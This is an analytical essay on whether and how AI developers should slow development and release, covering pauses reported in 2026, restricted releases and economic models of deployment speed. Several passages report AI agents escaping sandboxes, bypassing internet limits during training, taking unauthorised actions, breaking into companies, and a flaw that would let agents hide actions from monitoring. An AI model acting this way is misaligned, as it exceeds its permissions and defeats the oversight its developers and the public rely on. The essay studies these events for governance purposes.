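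She argued at greater length against the belief that nobody can hold back a valuable technology. By her account, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have no explicit agreement against genetically modifying people, and she thinks it would make them more competitive, yet they barely pursue it. Even when nobody objects, progress can be slow. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

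Grace suspected that people treat any force above zero as unlimited, assuming that economic pressure to build AI must overwhelm all resistance and that a temporary delay is worth nothing. She thought real forces were usually limited, so a rule that obstructs only some dangerous projects could still help.

Grace's examples show that restraint happens, but the strep A deaths show that it can do harm. Many of the examples also lack the competitive pressure that surrounds AI. A country that bans human cloning does not expect to lose a war or an industry to a country that allows it, while AI companies and governments do fear something like that. Grace replies that AI which would probably destroy its makers is not valuable to them either, so no deep economic force pushes them to build it. Tan's model of racing, in which developers deploy although they expect to lose by it, supports her in the extreme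 case where a system has almost no chance of working as intended, because developers then have nothing to gain by racing. At a 50% chance of success, however, the developers in the model race. Grace's reply therefore depends on developers being convinced that the danger is high, and most of them are not.

She also listed milder ways of slowing down than a ban. Companies could move money and staff from building larger models to understanding existing ones. They could agree in advance on precautions to take in defined situations, or share fewer research results. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues arranged to withhold nuclear research that could have helped Germany. Secrecy like this would slow rivals, but the company keeping the secret could still accumulate methods it hasn't used.

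By late 2026, the choice between slowing now and slowing later had narrowed. For anyone who shares Amodei's fear of a highly destructive swarm of AI agents within a year, the time to use the lead has already come. The disagreement about slowing in 2023 is then mostly of historical interest, and the pressing question is whether companies will use their lead to slow down, as those who argued for saving it said they would.

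### Changes to the promises

Anthropic had made the clearest promise to slow later. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment in February 2026. The revised policy no longer commits the company to pause if it lacks a significant lead. Leading companies are usually only a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead.

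*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical essay on the policy change, says Anthropic is abandoning its experiment in voluntary self-government. The critic doesn't accuse the company of no longer caring about safety, but writes that it will do what it thinks is right and outsiders must decide how much to trust it. The critic wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but thinks stopping merely to keep an old promise would look like self-sabotage.

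The change is strong evidence for Alexander's doubt that companies will play their part. A promise to slow down later is most useful if it binds the company when rivals are close behind, and the new policy releases Anthropic from its promise in that situation. But a unilateral pause might also have let a less careful developer take the lead, and the argument from leads is that careful developers should stay ahead to prevent this. A company that took the argument seriously could have made the same change in good faith.

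In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first, but he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he thinks the company would notice if it could not.

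OpenAI also changed its rules in 2026 and tightened those on security. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company called its safety rulebook outdated and was rewriting it, and that it was restricting network access and permissions in its research systems.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies slowed some of their work in 2026.

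| Company and period | How long | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Some reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and customer products |
| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Some training of unreleased models, and work on new product features | Other training |
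| OpenAI, September | At most 11 days | All training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Security tests, including AI agents trying to break out |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks | The start of pretraining for its next model | Other research, with some staff moved to safety and security |

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI used its August pause to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing used to investigate the break-in cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Under its new rules, the company expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

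Anthropic paused some AI training in the summer after break-ins by its own models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave security work to pretraining researchers. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. Axios also noted that neither of the two laboratories was stopping, and that both preferred to call it "pacing".

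The September pause was broader. On 20 September an OpenAI research model got limited access to the internet during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the automatic stop did not work as expected, so staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. The 30-minute rule from August presumably applied, so OpenAI seems to have missed its own standard within weeks. The company then paused all other work of this kind on its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested its defences again by attacking them. It also abandoned training of the model involved.

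OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, its AI agents tried to escape from their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used data compression tool. The pause therefore produced safety work that would have been difficult with weaker models, as the argument for slowing down late predicts. OpenAI ended the pause when it decided that its own conditions had been met.

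Anthropic's delay in November is different because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted it. The company wanted to protect its model weights better against theft and improve alignment before it trained a new generation of models. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also introduced an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier". During the wait, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. The wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. Anthropic has also held back general release of some new models, which Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to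 improve safety* reports as part of the same set of costly delays.

These pauses are evidence that companies will accept some delay as their systems become more dangerous, even without a law. The companies paused while rivals were close behind, which a simple model of racing would not predict. One commenter on the LessWrong post about Anthropic's delay wrote that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, neither company fell far behind the other, and the pauses are weaker evidence of what one company would do if its rival kept going.

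They were short, however. Six weeks is far less than the year or two that Amodei thinks it would take to reduce the risk greatly. At the invented growth rates used above, the effective size of the largest run would grow by a factor of about 1.3 in six weeks, so a delay this short creates hardly any overhang. The overhang argument is a reason to be careful about halts lasting years, which no company has proposed.

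### Could outsiders check the delays?

Outsiders know about the pauses mainly from the companies that made them. A critical post on the technology blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. The 14-day wait exempts research on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which work counts as that and which counts as capabilities work. Anthropic did not say in its announcement that anyone would check or publish which jobs used the new model.

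The blogger also found some evidence that the delay was real. In a prospectus dated 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the blogger believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The filing also shows that the delay was about a month old when Amodei announced it as a step towards the law he was proposing.

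On LessWrong, a commenter asked whether this was "safety-washing", meaning a routine gap presented as a sacrifice. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. This is plausible because, according to METR's study, three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October. Another commenter answered that if the company were secretly racing ahead during the delay, an employee would probably expose it. A third pointed to sacrifices that a routine gap would not involve, such as moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

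The stock market's response doesn't settle the question. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not expect the delay to do much commercial harm. But an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes at the close that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the delay.

Tech Trenches also contrasted Amodei's essay with a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress, which became public in October. Under the draft, a court could halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules on disclosing risks and reporting incidents, although an Anthropic policy lead later said the company would revise that part. In the essay, Amodei calls for a regulator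 that can block models without adequate safeguards, and for states to remain free to go further in most areas. A company's private lobbying is probably better evidence than its essays of what limits it will accept, though Anthropic may have changed its mind in the six weeks between the draft and the essay.

To address the lack of outside checks, Amodei proposes giving evaluators from bodies such as METR employee-level access, as banking supervisors sometimes have inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this, but Mowshowitz reports that they have let evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched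 every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes by 23 October.

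## Can the same lessons be had from restricted release?

The case for early release depends on developers being unable to get the same lessons with less risk. But a company has options between keeping a model for its own staff and selling it to everyone. It can give access only to chosen organisations, block some of the model's abilities or let outside evaluators examine it. OpenAI and Anthropic tried all of these with their strongest models in 2026.

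### Four release decisions

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that until June only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. This gave software defenders a chance to prepare before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic made the models generally available once it had stronger safeguards against cyber misuse.

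Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for the public, but according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an unauthorised group gained access in April, on the day Anthropic announced the model. A company can cut off such access, which it cannot do once weights are published.

In an October reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying. He was defending his company, and the estimate is vague, but four months is a long time when leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Much of the loss was probably time on the market. A hold on general release doesn't stop a company's own staff from using the model, so Anthropic could have lost four months of sales without falling four months behind in research.

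OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra generally but reserved its strongest cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Ordinary customers could therefore show OpenAI how people use Astra, while the testers could show it what Astra can do as a hacking tool. But if users find a way around the blocks on the public version, the abilities reserved for testers become available to everyone.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because of safety concerns raised by its own researchers. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept within the limits OpenAI gave it. OpenAI found this fault before any customer had used the model, and it is the sort of fault that would matter most in a near-AGI system.

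Anthropic disclosed a broader hold on 30 November, in the second of Amodei's essays on pacing AI. News reports sometimes merged it with the company's other delays. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week pause in the release of Anthropic's latest model, but the passages he quotes from the essay do not give the hold a length. The six weeks apply to pretraining for the next model. Amodei described two other measures separately:

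- Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which pushed back some launches. The pause lasts until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests.
- Anthropic also delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model. It limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

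The hold did not affect models already on sale. BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says it covers some of the company's frontier models, and Tech Trenches notes that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November. Amodei's wording also allows Anthropic to share the held models with chosen partners.

Better classifiers protect against customers who want to do harm, while closer monitoring of staff use protects against a model that acts against its users' wishes. A company that only improved its classifiers would still be exposed to the failures that led to the break-ins of 2026.

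| Case | Who could use the model | Main concern | What ends the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos, February to June | Partners working on cyber defence | Cyberattacks by users | Ended when safeguards improved |
| GPT-6 Astra, from September | General customers, with the strongest cyber abilities kept for a small group | Cyberattacks by users | OpenAI's judgment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | No general customers | Unauthorised actions by the model | OpenAI's judgment |
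| New Anthropic models, announced in November | No general customers | Misuse that classifiers would miss | Anthropic's judgment that its classifiers are good enough |

### How much time do defenders get?

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, offered a reason to restrict release even when the restriction can't last. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argued that governments cannot keep a dangerous AI ability in a few hands for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly. But there is a delay, which she called an adaptation buffer, between the first system with that ability and its wide availability. During that time, for example, software companies can fix weaknesses and makers of synthetic DNA can tighten checks on their customers.

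The buffer ends permanently when someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because nobody can then filter its use or withdraw it. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones overall. On cyber tasks, two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind.

Mythos allows a rough check of these figures. Constantin reports that Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The length of the buffer depends on when one starts counting.

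| Starting point | Month | Time until October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has the first Mythos-class models | February | About eight months |
| Anthropic announces Mythos | April | About six months |
| General release | June | About four months |

Partners with early access had several months more than everyone else. The true figures could be somewhat longer, since GLM-5.3 did not quite match Mythos. They could also be shorter, since the Chinese model may have had the ability before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic also campaigns for tight export controls on China, so it has a reason to emphasise how close Chinese developers are.

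Defenders' time to prepare runs from the date they get access to the date attackers do. Attackers might get past the safeguards on the developer's own product, use a rival's less guarded model, steal the weights or download an open-weight equivalent. The developer can influence only some of these routes, but it largely controls when defenders get access. Giving defenders access a month earlier always adds a month of preparation, whereas holding the model back from the public for an extra month adds none if an open-weight equivalent would arrive first.

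Withholding a model may delay *w* a little, because rivals can't use its answers to train cheaper copies. It also deprives them of proof that a particular ability is possible, unless the developer announces it.

Four to seven months is long enough for some kinds of adaptation but not others. The earlier cases give a rough idea of how long correction takes after a failure or, in the EU's case, after a release.

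| Adaptation | How long it took | Would it fit into four to seven months? |
|---|---|---|
| New circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010 | About five weeks | Yes |
| First changes to South Korean law after MERS | About two months | Yes |
| South Korea's emergency procedure for diagnostic tests | About a year | No |
| A new US aviation agency after the Grand Canyon collision | 26 months | No |
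| EU duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT | 32 months | No |

The buffer suits work that a limited number of experts can do under existing powers, such as finding and repairing flaws in widely used software. But a repair protects only those who install it, and a small hospital may take much longer to do so than a bank. The buffer is too short to pass a law or set up an inspection agency, so that work has to begin before the dangerous ability exists.

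The buffer is also useless if nobody outside the company knows it has begun. If a developer keeps a model secret for six months, without warning anyone or giving defenders access, defenders lose time they needed to prepare.

### What staff and chosen users miss

Employees are good testers in many ways. They use a model for long, difficult tasks with real tools, they know what it should do, and they can report problems to the people who built the model. OpenAI has used its employees' coding sessions to predict how new models will behave, which shows how informative their work can be.

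A restricted release has few users, however. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's 5,000 staff each have 20 conversations with a model every working day, or 100,000 a day in total. A fault that occurs once in 10 million conversations would appear about once in 100 working days, or nearly five months. For a 95% chance of seeing it, the company would need about 30 million conversations, which would take 300 working days, or well over a year. The public could have that many conversations within days.

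Simulation narrows this gap, but it requires past conversations to replay. Staff and chosen partners cannot supply varied enough conversations, because the company selected them for qualities most users lack.

Selection matters most for learning about misuse, because companies choose partners they trust and so exclude the people whose behaviour they need to learn about. According to Constantin, Amodei says that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Trusted partners, such as a bank's security team, would not have made such attempts. Hired testers can imitate attackers, but they can't reveal how many real ones there are, what they want or how long they will persist. Amodei also says that Anthropic's biological safeguards are strict, but he does not say that the blocked attempts led to them.

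### The danger of secret use

A company that withholds a model can still use it, and the public then knows less about what the company has. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* observes that the companies building the strongest systems will use them internally before anyone else can. If these systems do a growing share of AI research, progress could speed up without outsiders noticing. A misaligned system with access to that research could also interfere with its successors. Even if the systems behave well, their owner could gain economic and political power that no institution is ready to check.

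Companies can follow Apollo's recommendations without a general release. Apollo recommended that they decide in advance who may use a model internally and with what permissions, look for signs of scheming, give governments important information about internal use, and prepare emergency plans with them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that if a company builds AGI secretly, a small group of insiders must decide whether it is aligned. They will be in a hurry, are likely to share the same blind spots, and cannot consult most of the people who could spot their mistakes. Secrecy would also leave a few executives, and perhaps a few officials, in control of an extremely powerful technology before the public knew it existed.

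This is an argument for publishing information, which a company can do without selling access. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball (2024), in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*, had already proposed that developers disclose what their new systems can do, what goals they train them to have and why they consider them safe, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Publishing this also has a drawback, since news of a breakthrough can spur rivals.

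Events in 2026 support the worry about secrecy. According to KTVU, Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May. It did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Other developers could have used the lesson in those four months. On 28 September the research organisation Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. It found tactics consistent with those of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently say whose agents they were. Outsiders may have no way to trace an attack when a company's agents act from inside its own systems.

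Restricted access also means that somebody decides who gets it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. The article also relays a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to conduct offensive cyber operations.

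Such decisions can undermine the adaptation buffer. A foreign hospital that loses access to the best defensive tool will still face attackers who can use an open-weight equivalent once one appears. A government can also turn a model into a weapon even if its developer restricted it for defensive reasons. General release would not prevent that, but it would let more people understand what the weapon can do.

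Rules about when to withhold a model can make companies less candid. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, discusses this as one justification for the change to Anthropic's safety policy. Under the old policy, reaching a higher capability threshold would have triggered very burdensome precautions or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it, which could have given a misleading picture of the risk. A rule that automatically restricted release would create the same incentive unless someone outside the company judged whether a model had reached the threshold.

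### What outside evaluators had seen by December 2026

Outside evaluators could supply that judgment if they had enough access, but in 2024 they often had little. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred from Anthropic's published documents that the UK AI Security Institute had received only shallow access to that model. The post raised the concern that evaluators with shallow access might miss a dangerous ability that users would eventually find, since users have much more time and can apply techniques invented later. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let external testers turn its safety filters down or off.

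By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had embedded three organisations, which Johnson names as METR, the consulting firm Accenture, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats. Johnson describes their access to Anthropic's models as "employee-like". METR's study of the company's pace is the clearest example of what such access makes possible, because public releases would not have given its researchers the internal data they used.

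OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's commitment. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in its internal systems, which shows that outsiders can find faults there too.

Mowshowitz pointed out that, in practice, this access has fallen short of an employee's. Readers outside the company get even less, because Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence.

Evaluators of this kind can warn people, but they cannot stop a release or an internal project. Mowshowitz similarly thinks a company could satisfy audits and risk reports in general on paper. He cites Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law alongside its own separate policy. He still values the companies' risk reports because they often reveal things that embarrass the companies.

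Amodei's proposed law would partly address these objections. Scripps News reports that it would extend risk assessments to models that companies use only internally, and WPXI reports that government agencies or organisations they license would carry out mandatory testing. Until such a law exists, developers can dismiss evaluators they find inconvenient.

### Which lessons need the public?

Developers can learn most of what they need to know about a model's dangerous abilities from evaluators, staff and selected partners. These groups can also find many alignment faults, as the internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra did. General release adds little to what they can find, and alignment faults are safer to discover in a monitored system with few users.

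| Lesson | Best source | What that source misses |
|---|---|---|
| How strong a model's cyber or biological abilities are | Evaluators with filters off, and expert partners | Techniques that users invent later |
| Whether a model exceeds its permissions | Monitored internal use and realistic tests | Conduct in rare situations nobody has set up |
| How fast a company's private models are improving | Embedded evaluators | Evidence the company redacts before publication |
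| Who tries to misuse a model, and how | General release with monitoring | Misuse that the company doesn't detect |
| How people come to depend on AI | General release over months or years | Effects that users do not report |
| How schools, courts and employers adjust | General release over years | Effects of abilities that the public version lacks |

Restricted release fails in the last three rows, and selecting users more carefully would not fix it. A thousand approved testers cannot show how teachers will set homework when every pupil has a strong model, or which workers employers will stop hiring. People change their habits because others have changed theirs, so these effects appear only when use is common. Giving a model to forty companies and measuring only those companies would not show its effect on the labour market, because that effect also depends on how their rivals respond.

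Political attention also seems to depend on wide use, as ChatGPT's effect on the EU's AI Act suggests. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release can attract attention too, but the public has to take the company's word for it and may suspect it of advertising. Tech Trenches makes this criticism of Anthropic, noting how often its warnings in 2026 came around the time of a product launch or fundraising step.

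Companies can release some of a model's abilities to the public and restrict others. OpenAI did this with Astra, which let the public adapt to a stronger general assistant while a small group studied its most dangerous abilities. If the filters work, this arrangement provides most of the social lessons at a much lower risk of misuse. Anthropic, however, held back its newest models because it concluded that its filters were not yet good enough for them.

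Open-weight models limit how long such a hold is useful. If an equivalent model will be downloadable in four to seven months, the public will get access to the ability anyway. Releasing a filtered, monitored product before then gives small firms and ordinary users some time to defend themselves with it, as the June release of Mythos did about four months before Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up. If the hold outlasted the open-weight lag, many people would first encounter the ability in a form that nobody could switch off.

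This reasoning applies to misuse, where the danger comes from who has the model, but not to a model that might escape its developer's control. A competitor's open-weight system doesn't make such a model safer to release, and customers' experience with a filtered chatbot would reveal little about how the underlying model behaves with broad permissions. The useful lessons about loss of control come from inside the company, where outsiders currently see only what the developer allows.

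## How fast should release go when both use and waiting teach something?

People learn things from wider use of an AI system that they could not have learned otherwise, but they may be unable to undo that use if the system turns out to be harmful. They also learn from waiting while use stays fixed, which is safer but delays the benefits. A regulator deciding how fast release should go has to weigh these two ways of learning against each other.

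*Technology Speed Limits*, by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), combines learning from use and learning from waiting in one mathematical model. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology and can raise the level but never lower it. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had roughly this form.

In the model, nobody knows at first whether the technology is beneficial or harmful. People learn more as the technology's level rises and as time passes. Some side effects appear only after the technology has reached a high level and enough time has gone by, as the damage from leaded petrol did. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it takes harm less seriously than society does, because other people suffer much of it or because the firm stands to gain unusually much from success.

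### The model in symbols

Let ℓ be the level of the technology in period t, which never falls from one period to the next. Let θ be 1 if the technology is beneficial and 0 if it is harmful. Society's payoff in each period is v(θ, ℓ), which is zero when ℓ is zero, rises with ℓ if θ = 1 and falls with ℓ if θ = 0.

The firm's payoff is f(v), where f is increasing and convex and f(0) = 0. Because f is convex, the firm gives a unit of loss at most as much weight as a unit of gain, and possibly much less.

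Let μ be the probability that the technology is beneficial, given what people have learned at the present level and date. Society's expected payoff in one period is then

V = μ × v(1, ℓ) + (1 − μ) × v(0, ℓ)

A regulator in full control of the technology would choose levels to maximise the expected total of V over all periods, discounting later ones. The best level in period t is the cap, c(t). It depends on what the regulator has learned by then, so the solution is a plan for responding to new information rather than a fixed timetable.

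The adaptive speed limit turns this plan into a rule for the firm. In each period the firm may choose any level up to a cap, c(t), without penalty, but faces an infinite penalty for exceeding it. Bad news can stop the cap from rising, but the cap never falls, because the technology cannot be withdrawn.

### A two-year example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology has a 70% chance of being beneficial. In full release it yields 10 a year if it is beneficial and −20 if it is harmful. A small release, at a tenth of the scale, yields a tenth as much either way. Nobody learns anything from a technology that no one uses, and the first year of use reveals nothing until it is over. By the second year, a small release has an 80% chance of revealing the truth. The firm counts gains in full but only a quarter of the harm. (The example leaves out discounting.)

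After a small release, the regulator allows full release in the second year unless people have learned that the technology is harmful.

| First-year choice | Two-year total if beneficial | Two-year total if harmful | Average for society | Average for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 20 | −40 | 2 | 11 |
| Small release | 11 | −7.6 | 5.42 | 7.13 |

The firm does better with the full release but society does better with the small one, so the regulator would limit the firm to the small release in the first year.

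The difference of 3.42 has three parts. Starting small gives up 6.3 of first-year benefits on average and avoids 5.4 of first-year harm, so caution would be a mistake if only the first year counted. It also avoids 4.32 of second-year harm, because people who discover the danger can still refuse to go further. This last amount is the option value of going slowly. If the small release taught people nothing, that value would be zero, and full release at once would be better.

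### What the two theorems establish

A regulator usually does not know what the firm has learned privately or how much it cares about harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore judge each rule by its worst case, which is society's lowest expected payoff across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have. Under Theorem 1, none of the many alternatives they consider, including taxes that rise with the level of the technology, has a better worst case than the adaptive speed limit.

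The proof first considers a firm that knows no more than the regulator. No rule can then do better than the regulator's own plan, so no rule can guarantee more than that plan's value. Koh and Sanguanmoo then show that private knowledge cannot make society worse off under the cap. A firm that stops below the cap has decided that going further isn't worthwhile, and since society minds the harm at least as much as the firm does, it is also better off if the firm stops there.

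In the example, the guarantee is 5.42. If the firm secretly knew the truth from the start, it would never release a harmful technology, and the average for society would rise to 7.7.

A tax on release would be less reliable than a speed limit. An optimistic firm might pay it and release everything, while a cautious one might skip even the small release that people would have learned from. This is why firms pay nothing for releases below the speed limit's cap.

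Theorem 2 concerns whether the regulator would keep to the adaptive speed limit. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no other rule would do at least as well in every case still possible and better in some. Theorem 2 shows that, when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that also gives the best guarantee against every kind of learning and preference.

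Koh and Sanguanmoo describe three ways a rule can fail this test. A firm might behave strategically to influence a regulator who it knows will revise the rule. The regulator might rule out possibilities that had justified the original design, or might lose the incentive to follow through once the technology has advanced. This result is useful for anyone who doubts promises to slow down later, but it covers only a regulator who shares society's interests and faces no outside competition. The model therefore leaves out the pressure from rivals that led Anthropic to loosen its pledge to pause.

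### When waiting also buys time for remedies

In the model so far, waiting has been useful only because people learn from it. They can also use the time to make a harmful technology safe, by writing laws, building institutions or doing safety research. Koh and Sanguanmoo add this to the model by letting a harmful technology become beneficial at a rate λ, which may be lower at higher levels of the technology because large-scale harm is harder to repair. An adaptive speed limit, recalculated to allow for these repairs, still gives the best guarantee and is still the only one that is time-consistent.

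If people in the example have a 50% chance of repairing a harmful technology by the second year after a small release, and no chance after a full one, society's average from starting small rises from 5.42 to 7.76, while its average from full release stays at 2. The case for going slowly is strongest when people use the delay both to learn and to fix what they find.

### Why other economic models reach different answers

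In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that may or may not cause a disaster. People learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming. They find that adoption should be gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, because there is more to lose if people adopt it too soon.

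Joshua Gans (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He assumes that regulators discover harms only through real use, so waiting teaches them nothing, and faster adoption lets them find and correct problems sooner. The case for speed is stronger if people can reverse adoption. This is the economic argument closest to OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, and both depend on being able to correct early failures.

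In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles also assume that people learn by using a system, but they let developers test it on a limited scale before releasing it widely. They find that requiring approval or testing is not enough to produce the best outcome for society. Mandatory testing combined with liability for harm comes close when tests are cheap, because a developer that will have to pay for the damage has a reason to act on the results.

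Two other models leave out learning and treat the risk as known. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how long people should use an AI that speeds up growth but could kill everyone. In one of his examples, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year, and people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. The expected loss is 6% of consumption, less than the 10% gain, so they use the AI.

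As people grow richer, they value life more relative to further consumption. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption about preferences, they should stop after 40 years, when the loss catches up with the gain and the chance of extinction has reached about one in three. If extra consumption loses its appeal faster, as it does under another standard assumption, they should stop after about four and a half years, when the chance of extinction has reached about 4%. These answers differ only because they assume different things about how much people value getting richer, and no experiment with an AI system could settle which is right.

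Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster progress can lower total risk. If each stage of technology carries a certain danger per year, moving through it quickly means fewer years of exposure. A richer society also spends more on safety. This reasoning holds only if the danger comes from remaining at a stage. If it comes from entering a new stage unprepared, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, speed does not reduce it.

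The philosopher Nick Bostrom treats building superintelligence and deploying it as separate steps in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He counts only the interests of people already alive. If they would otherwise live another 40 years on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 97%. In many of his scenarios, developers should reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when safety work is most productive. His conclusion would change greatly if future generations counted, because a catastrophe would also prevent their lives.

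These models disagree mostly because they assume different ways of learning and count different losses. Koh and Sanguanmoo's contribution is to allow learning from both use and waiting, so a regulator can ask how much people learn from each. For AI, the answer varies by subject, since use teaches people more about misuse than about dangerous abilities.

### What the speed-limit model leaves out

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model there is one firm. If a rival outside the regulator's reach goes ahead, holding back the regulated firm no longer preserves the option of stopping. Suppose that in the example a less careful rival might fully release its own version if the firm starts small, but would stay out if the firm released everything. Suppose also that the rival's version has only a 60% chance of being beneficial, so that releasing it scores −4 over two years. If r is the chance that the rival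 steps in, the speed limit is better than letting the firm go ahead when

5.42(1 − r) − 4r > 2

This holds if r is below about 36%. A careful leader's case for speed therefore depends on how likely its rival is to replace it and how much worse the rival's system would be. The threshold for r would be higher if the rival were less dangerous.

The infinite penalty also assumes perfect enforcement. A real regulator has to find out about a breach before it can fine a company or take it to court. Google's break-ins during a test in May 2026 were not disclosed until September. The regulator in the model always knows what level the technology has reached, while outsiders often don't know which AI models a company is using internally.

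The model also makes learning easier than it usually is. What people know depends only on the current level and date, not on how long anyone has used the technology. In the example, a firm that released nothing in the first year and made a small release in the second would immediately know as much as one that had started a year earlier. Society would average 5.32, nearly as much as with the early small release. If people needed a full year of use to learn anything, the delay would leave them no wiser in the second year, and the average would fall to 1. Learning how people come to depend on a chatbot also takes prolonged use.

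In the model, a harmful technology does harm at every level of use. Many people who worry about AI instead expect a system that is useful up to some point and catastrophic beyond it. A regulator could then see years of good results at low levels without learning what will happen at high ones. The regulator can set the cap to allow for weak evidence, but only if it knows that the evidence is weak.

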